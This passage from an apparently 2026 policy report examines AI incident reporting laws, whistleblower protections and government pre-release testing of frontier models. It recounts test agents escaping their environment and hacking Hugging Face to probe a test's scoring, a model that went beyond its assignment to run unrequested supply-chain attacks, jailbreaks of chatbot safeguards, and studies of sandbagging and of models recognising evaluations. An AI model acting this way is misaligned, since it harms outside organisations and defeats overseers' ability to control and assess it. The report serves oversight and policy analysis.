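| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about the agents' activity | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–6 | The server fails, and staff find that someone or something has taken administrator control of it | Incident responders; the maker of the server software, which OpenAI tells about the flaw |
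| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI yet |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a breach | The public |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects it to the breach | OpenAI's leadership and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

When Hugging Face announced the breach, it knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. According to KQED, Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20 it contacted Hugging Face again to have some stolen credentials revoked, but Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI's own monitoring had started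 the investigation, but the company needed information from Hugging Face to work out what its agents had done.

OpenAI was better at detecting the activity than at classifying it. The June alert came two weeks before the attack, and responders traced it to the right test. But they treated the activity as a side effect of that test, and in early July they treated the damage as the result of a compromised server. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not realize at the time how significant the agents' messages to each other were. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but outsiders can't easily check that estimate.

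OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, for an independent analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the 91-page analysis to July 7 to 13. The analysis found that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked, whereas many news stories had described an attempt to steal the answers. The limit excluded May and June, when OpenAI's staff had their best chances to stop the agents, so the public has mostly OpenAI's own account of those months.

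The initial-response section of OpenAI's report describes work with lawyers, security consultants and the affected companies, but does not mention notifying a government. California did not require the company to report the hack. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

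### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
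- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, which rules out the first and third kinds, and the damage was far below the billion dollars in the definition of catastrophic risk. The fourth kind is more arguable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and the agents got around its controls. But a lawyer could say that they broke through the controls without deceiving anyone, or that the episode did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. Snow's statement suggests that the state would accept this reading or a similar one.

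The legislature deliberately chose a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. An analysis for the California Assembly lists an amendment to SB 53 that limited some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm". As a result, a foreign spy could copy a lab's best model, and the lab would not have to tell California unless somebody got hurt. The 24-hour deadline for emergencies applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so a model that is out of control and about to hurt someone for the first time may not trigger it.

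*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that governments need better requirements for sharing information. OpenAI reached a similar view about SB 53. In August it asked California to require labs to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That description closely matches the Hugging Face attack. However, a duty to monitor for such events doesn't by itself require labs to report them to the state.

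### Deadlines, and a worked example

California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York largely adopts California's categories of incident but allows only 72 hours to report them.

The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. They have ten days to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. After the first report, they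 send updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Suppose that at nine in the morning on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large lab discovers and confirms that something has gone wrong with one of its agents. The lab has signed the European Code, and the model is already on sale in Europe. The date by which it must tell each authority depends on what happened:

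| What happened | California | New York | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke into a hospital's network and copied files; nobody was hurt | No report | No report | March 6 |
| The break-in seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operation; nobody was hurt | No report | No report | March 3 |
| The lab lost control of the agent, and the break-in injured a patient | March 16 | March 4 | March 6 |
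| The same, and other patients are in immediate danger | March 2 | March 4 at the latest | March 6 |
| The agent deceived the lab's own monitors in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk; no harm yet | March 16 | March 4 | Probably no report |
| A thief copied the model's weights; nobody was hurt | No report | No report | March 6 |
| The lab stopped the agent at the hospital's login page | No report | No report | No report |

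Illinois also requires incident reports starting in 2027. Its Act mostly combines California's definitions with New York's additions, so labs would probably have to report the same events there, most likely on New York's dates.

The European reporting deadlines apply only if the model is on the market. If the agent runs on a research model that the lab never intends to sell, the AI Act's research exemption may apply, and the lab might not have to report the first break-in to anyone. The Hugging Face attack was close to this case. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20, so a report to the AI Office would have been due by July 25. OpenAI could have argued that the Code didn't apply, since the main model was for internal use only and the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol were not the version it sold. The AI Office keeps such reports confidential, so outsiders would not see one even if OpenAI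 had sent it.

A shorter deadline would have made little difference in that case. OpenAI told the public one day after it made the connection, sooner than any of these laws would have required. A report would have been useful in late May or June, when no third party had complained and the law did not cover what the staff were seeing.

### Later incidents and voluntary reporting

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also left their test environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty tests dated back to April. MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, reported that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website during other tests between May and August. None of these events appears to have injured anyone, so California's reporting duty probably did not apply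 to them either, unless they fell under the fourth category.

On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The practices concern an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's official term for AI. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of the definition, such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in control. The definition doesn't require that anyone get hurt.

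In the reporting stage, a lab first meets any existing legal duties, such as reporting a cyber incident to CISA. It then voluntarily shares details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Finally, it tells the public where appropriate, as early as feasible.

Under this definition, what OpenAI's internal team saw around May 26 would probably have counted, because agents had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to. With a 72-hour deadline like New York's, a report would have gone out by about May 29, six weeks before the attack. This assumes that the team recognised what it was seeing and told somebody, and in practice that did not lead to action even inside the company. But a federal expert who read the report might have asked how the agents got out and whether OpenAI should keep testing them in the same place.

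The federal government may yet require companies to report incidents. Jay Clayton, who heads the president's Super Intelligence Force, said on October 17 that a central priority was to settle how companies report incidents and how government and industry respond. MeriTalk reports that he cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. The force has until about February 1, 2027, 120 days from October 4, to make its recommendations. A narrower Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

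### After the government finds out

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. He sued the company in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

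In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI would keep working constructively with the state (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

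If the figure of 80 incidents is right, California learned it because one of them became a public scandal and led to an investigation. The reporting law had been in force since January, but its threshold was too high to cover even the incident that caused the scandal. The state still doesn't have the details it wants. A subpoena can compel answers that a reporting law doesn't require, but investigators have to know there is something to ask about, and a company can dispute the subpoena's scope for months.

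### Whistleblowers

An employee who saw an event can report it without the company's lawyers agreeing that it was reportable, which avoids several of the failures above. Legal protection depends on the employee's job, the subject of the report and who receives it. The table compares California's law with the main federal bill and the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

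| | California SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending in Congress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| For disclosing what | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | A violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
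| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The employer or an authority; the public in limited cases, such as an imminent danger | Federal authorities, Congress, or people inside the company |

SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. An officer accused in a disclosure isn't shown it. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

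These protections cover only some employees. If an OpenAI engineer whose job was to maintain servers had seen in May that agents were reaching the internet, SB 53's special protections probably wouldn't have applied. A safety researcher would have had them, but only with reasonable cause to believe that the agents posed a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, or that OpenAI had violated the Act. A worry that the agents might hack another company would not have been enough. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees and might have protected the engineer if they reasonably believed the company was breaking some law. Neither SB 53's list of who can receive reports nor its internal channel includes journalists or state legislators.

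The European rules are broader, and the AI Office has run a channel for tips about AI since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco can send the office a tip but would struggle to use European employment protections against an American employer. A federal law would matter more to most staff at American labs. The bill in Congress would forbid employers from making people sign away its protections, including through compulsory arbitration.

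Contracts can deter whistleblowers because much of a lab employee's wealth may be in shares of a private company, which the employee can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said that the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Soon after the story came out, OpenAI dropped the threat to shares already earned and released most former staff from the promise.

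SB 53 now bans any contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. That should make a clause like OpenAI's unenforceable against a safety researcher who goes to the Attorney General, though not necessarily against one who talks to a newspaper. A broad confidentiality agreement can discourage people from speaking even if it is unenforceable. Employees usually have to judge alone, before hiring a lawyer, whether a danger is "specific and substantial", and if they get it wrong they risk losing their job and perhaps a great deal of money.

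Past disclosures have mostly changed rules and contracts. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks. The next month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley pressed OpenAI about those agreements and introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025.

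Employees have sometimes revealed incidents, but late. In July 2024 the New York Times, citing people who knew of the event, reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public or law enforcement, because it thought the hacker was a private individual and no customer data was lost. It is hard to find a case where an employee's warning gave a government enough time to prevent an incident. Bonta's office is now asking anyone with information about OpenAI to contact the office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

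### Would mandatory reports backfire?

Some people worry that a broader reporting law would bury agencies in trivial reports, as happened to a degree with personal data. After the EU's privacy law introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches in 2018, companies that feared a fine for staying silent called the British regulator to be safe. The regulator said it was getting about 500 calls a week about breaches, and that roughly a third turned out not to need reporting.

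That rule applied to nearly every organisation in the country, though, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. If six labs each had 80 loss-of-control events a year (OpenAI's figure, assuming it covers a year), an agency would receive 480 reports, or about nine a week. A small team could read them, but it might struggle to understand them because each could involve thousands of agents and weeks of logs. That is a reason to hire better staff rather than ask for fewer reports.

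There is better evidence for the concern about candour. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers who direct the response to a data breach often tell investigators to write less down, so that opponents in a lawsuit will have less to obtain. OpenAI's report describes CrowdStrike, the security firm, as one of the experts retained to assist its outside counsel. This common arrangement can keep an expert's documents confidential. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own count of incidents against the company, which may encourage more such arrangements and discourage labs from keeping a count.

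Aviation had this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a reporting programme but realised that pilots would not confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which could not punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Accidents and certain serious incidents must still be reported to the government under a separate rule.

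American AI policy has parts of both systems. Under the October practices, labs report near-misses to CAISSI and an NSA centre, neither of which fines companies, but a lab can decline to take part, and sharing does not protect it from lawsuits. SB 53 makes reporting compulsory, but for almost nothing less serious than injury or catastrophe, and the state's Attorney General, who can sue over violations, may also handle the reports. Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and also wants labs to be candid with it. The aviation record suggests that labs will be more candid if they report near-misses to a body that does not enforce the rules.

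## Government testing of models before release

A government body that can test a model before release may find problems while the lab still has time to fix them, whereas incident reports reach officials after something has gone wrong. Labs in Britain and the United States allow such tests by agreement, since neither country's national law requires them.

A test usually goes through these steps:

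1. The lab and the testing body sign an agreement on access, confidentiality and trade secrets.
2. The lab supplies one or more versions of the model, such as an early snapshot, the version it expects to release, or a "helpful-only" version without refusals.
3. The two sides settle how much of the system the testers can see and change.
4. The testers run their tests for days or weeks.
5. They report to the lab, usually in confidence, and the lab decides what to change.
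6. The lab, the testers or both may publish a summary. Often this is just a short passage in the lab's own system card.

Testing an early version of a model gives the lab more time to fix problems, but further training may change the model before release. A late version is closer to what the public will get, but by then the company has probably set a launch date. At a White House meeting in August 2026, officials encouraged companies to send versions as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

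### What each level of access can show

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) sets out the main argument about access. With black-box access, testers can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect its weights and internal calculations, and retrain it. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to documents about how the company trained, tested and deployed the system. The table splits these into finer levels.

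| Access | What testers can do | What they can learn | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Send prompts to the product | Whether a particular attack gets past the safeguards | What the model could do without safeguards, or whether an untried attack would work |
| Safeguards removed | Prompt a version without refusals or filters | What the model could do for someone who steals it or defeats its safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to defeat, or whether the model is underperforming on purpose |
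| Internal states | Read the model's internal calculations as it works | Signs that it recognises a test or is concealing something | Whether those signs are reliable |
| Weights | Retrain and alter the model | Abilities that prompting alone does not bring out | How the company uses the model |
| Company records | Read training and usage documents, and question staff | Whether the tested version matches the one in use, and what the model does internally | Anything the company didn't record or hand over |

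A government can get the first level without asking anyone. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. It gave two of them a scenario about a bomb and the other two one about the electrical grid. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the investigators bypassed the safeguards on all four and got a plan from each in under 12 hours. Experts they consulted confirmed that the explosives would work.

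The GAO showed that the safeguards could fail, but not how often. It agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the products, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so it is harder to tell how much the models contributed. The products were already on sale, so the same dangerous answers had been available to everyone else.

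Even with more access, testers may be unable to tell whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues, including researchers at AISI, studied this problem using two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which would underperform under certain conditions. The other team, which didn't know which ones, couldn't reliably identify them. Black-box methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that read the models' internal states looked more promising but raised false alarms. Retraining worked best at recovering the hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough. However, retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

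The experiment used models that people had built to underperform, and a model that learned to do so by itself might be easier or harder to catch. Still, the result gives testers a good reason to ask for permission to retrain a model. Labs are reluctant because sharing the weights increases the risk that someone will steal the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that testers could run white-box methods remotely without receiving the weights, or work at a secure site under a confidentiality agreement.

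### The British institute

AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and studies what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards hold. It is not a regulator and cannot compel a lab to hand over a model. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies AISI has roughly $80 million.

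The institute publishes a good deal about its methods, and anyone can download Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had tested more than 30 models and found universal jailbreaks (methods that get past the safeguards on a wide range of requests) in every system it examined. But these jailbreaks were becoming harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

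In April 2026 AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not complete a second test, "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system.

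In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate success rates precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap, so the company-network results alone don't establish that the newer version was better. The first success on Cooling Tower is perhaps stronger evidence of progress.

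AISI warned that its networks were easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests show that these models could carry out long attacks on poorly defended networks, but not that they could successfully attack a bank with a competent security team.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute's September results show that in 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra went beyond its assignment and, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on) against other targets. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The rate could be lower with the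 filters on.

AISI reported this on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out the model. So even when a testing body publishes its results, customers may have to decide whether to use a model before those results are available. AISI's access also depends partly on the US government, which has asked labs to withhold models from British testers.

### When findings changed a product

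The clearest cases involve safeguards, which a lab can repair faster than it can retrain a model. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre, then called CAISI, had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

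CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found these flaws in the released version. Some problems appear only when a model works with a browser, accounts and other software, so continued access after launch can be as useful as testing beforehand.

AISI worked on the same product's defences against biological misuse. Its testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to changes in the software, the filters or OpenAI's enforcement of its rules. Anthropic reported that government testers of its own filters could hide harmful requests in a cipher, and that one universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards.

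These accounts come mostly from the companies, which have reason to mention findings they acted on. In April 2026, AISI's testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI then supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI launched the model without that check, as it was entitled to do.

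The US government used an export-control order to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Soon afterwards, in June 2026, it worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned to the market, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The case may therefore be better evidence of the order's influence than of the test findings' influence.

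### The American centre

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, the federal standards agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and gave it a new list of tasks, which Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* summarises. It was to develop voluntary standards, make agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and assess foreign AI systems. It has since published evaluations of several Chinese models.

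The centre's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. In May 2026 Commerce announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports. White House officials then told the centre to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order.

That detail comes from the Wall Street Journal, which was also the first to report, in June 2026, that the centre had stopped publishing its work. Hindustan Times carries the story, by the Journal's Amrith Ramkumar, under the title *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His unnamed sources said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The centre continued to test models internally. In her published reply,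 a White House spokeswoman did not address the halt but said that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together.

The later evidence mostly fits the Journal's account. In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press also said the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some of its work has still come out through a partner, the data company Scale AI, which in October published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISSI. The roughly 30 models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful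 use.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left within a week of taking over in April 2026. The Journal reported that the White House asked him to resign, and that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head since then.

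Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear this could lead the centre to alter or tone down its findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence. Outsiders could better judge the effect of this arrangement if CAISI published its results, because they could then see any change in its standards.

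### What Executive Order 14409 establishes

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of reviewing frontier models. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order doesn't mention its testing centre. Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days to create the following process:

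1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The access is subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
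4. The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the lab releases the model to partners, although many news stories describe them as the period before public release. Suppose a lab plans to give its model to selected banks and utilities on March 31 and to everyone else on April 30. The government could have it as early as March 1, two months before the public gets it. But the order sets no minimum, so the lab could wait until March 30 to hand it over.

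Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order doesn't require the testers to tell the lab what they found, or the lab to fix anything. It gives no deadline for the NSA's decision.

The threshold is classified, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. The NSA's director decides whether a model meets a standard that the NSA helps to set. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outside experts can catch errors in the process. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend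 on AI labs for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

The government has reason to keep its test questions secret, because labs can train models to do well on questions they have seen and a published list of dangerous skills might help an attacker. But officials could still publish the rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, which for decades have used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

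### The framework that nobody published

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and presented it to companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, on August 4. People briefed on it told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several agencies would take part in the 30-day review. During that time, the government would limit which employees could use a model, store it in a high-security environment and log who had access.

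It isn't clear whether this means the government would hold a copy of the weights. The storage provisions suggest it might, but a secure connection to the lab's own servers could also fit the description. The difference would matter a great deal to a lab worried about theft and to testers who wanted to retrain the model.

The administration did not publish the framework, and the order did not require it to. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). That explains why the administration thought it could withhold the document, but not what harm publishing it would do.

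Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and later sued. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article from the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that these include a seven-page document dated July 31 called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government had not published the framework by early November.

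For the framework itself, the government cited exemptions for classified information, material that another law protects, and privileged communications within the government. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the final document contains classified passages. A court might also question whether an internal communication is still privileged after officials have discussed its contents with several companies. The government may have good answers, but it has not given them publicly.

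Companies outside the meetings don't know whether the framework covers them or how to take part, and even some who follow the process closely seem unsure. In September a source told Axios that the definition of a frontier model was little more than the government telling industry "you know what I mean" (Axios' second *Scoop* (2026)).

### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the government now effectively licenses frontier models. He bases this mostly on events in June. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman had planned to open it to everyone and called the change "bad news".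 On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner acknowledges that no single step amounts to licensing. But he argues that a lab that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will find it hard to refuse a government request. He also fears that a president could abuse this power. In his hypothetical example, officials secretly make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's.

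The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise called the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", so Conner's politics don't fully explain the criticism. OpenAI complied with the government's request in June but did not want such arrangements to become permanent, according to RANE (2026).

The administration's main answer is section 3(c) of the order, which rules out mandatory licensing. The order also describes its policy as working "collaboratively" with companies and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". In September a White House official said only that the administration was continuing to work with industry on the framework.

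Both sides are partly right. Legally, a lab can launch a model without joining the framework. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration also could not have created compulsory licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. But section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, so it does not affect the government's powers under export-control law. Those powers seem to have been enough to change how OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, without any formal order against the company.

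The companies might be better off in some ways under an actual licensing law, which would normally set criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. De Mooy wants the framework to have similar protections, including automatic permission to release a model when the review period ends, unless the government names a legal power to extend the restriction and explains why. Conner would have Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that nobody outside the executive can tell.

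### What the tests can miss

So far, few of the largest American labs have stayed out of the voluntary tests. In June, Meta was the last major holdout from government review, and it said it hoped to sign soon, according to a New York Times report cited by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #4*. But a lab that joins under pressure may leave when the pressure ends, and it may give as little access as it can. The framework also leaves out open models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them, so testing them could prevent harm only if it happened before release.

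Time is a more basic limit. Suppose a model completes a certain attack in 3% of attempts. Testers who try ten times have a 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, chance of seeing no success, so they would probably conclude that the model can't do it. A criminal who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or roughly 95%, chance of succeeding at least once. More attempts help, but each run of a long cyber test uses a lot of computing power, and testers need time to look for better prompts and tools. A month is probably enough to find many serious problems, but not to show that none are left.

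Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a 0.83 probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and humans scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour. But the study is old for this field, and newer models may well be better at recognising tests. A clean test result would then be weaker evidence of how a model acts in ordinary use.

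The problem is probably worse for tests of behaviour than for tests of skill. When Mythos Preview took over AISI's network, it proved that it had the skill to do so, whether or not it had detected that the network was fake. Even if Astra had stayed within its assignment in every run, AISI could not have been sure it would do the same on a real network.

The American process is also narrow. The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens might not qualify. The framework reportedly refers to "national security risks", which may be broader, though outsiders can't check. CAISI works on biological and chemical risks, but it has a budget of $10 million and no permanent head.

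Both the order and the reported framework tie government access to a planned release. A developer may ask about a model still in training, but the order doesn't provide for access to a model the developer intends to keep for its own staff. OpenAI never meant to release the research model responsible for most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack, so the 30-day review before release would not have started.

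## Inspections, audits and evaluators inside the labs

A test shows what a model does in front of the testers, but not whether the company ran the checks it promised, how its staff use the model, or what its monitoring systems recently detected. Outsiders can learn those things only by reading the company's records, questioning its staff or working in its offices. A regulator may have the legal power to require this access. Otherwise, the company has to hire an auditor or invite evaluators in.

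### What the European Commission can demand

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act give the Commission powers that no American agency has over AI developers. The AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. A full case would go roughly like this:

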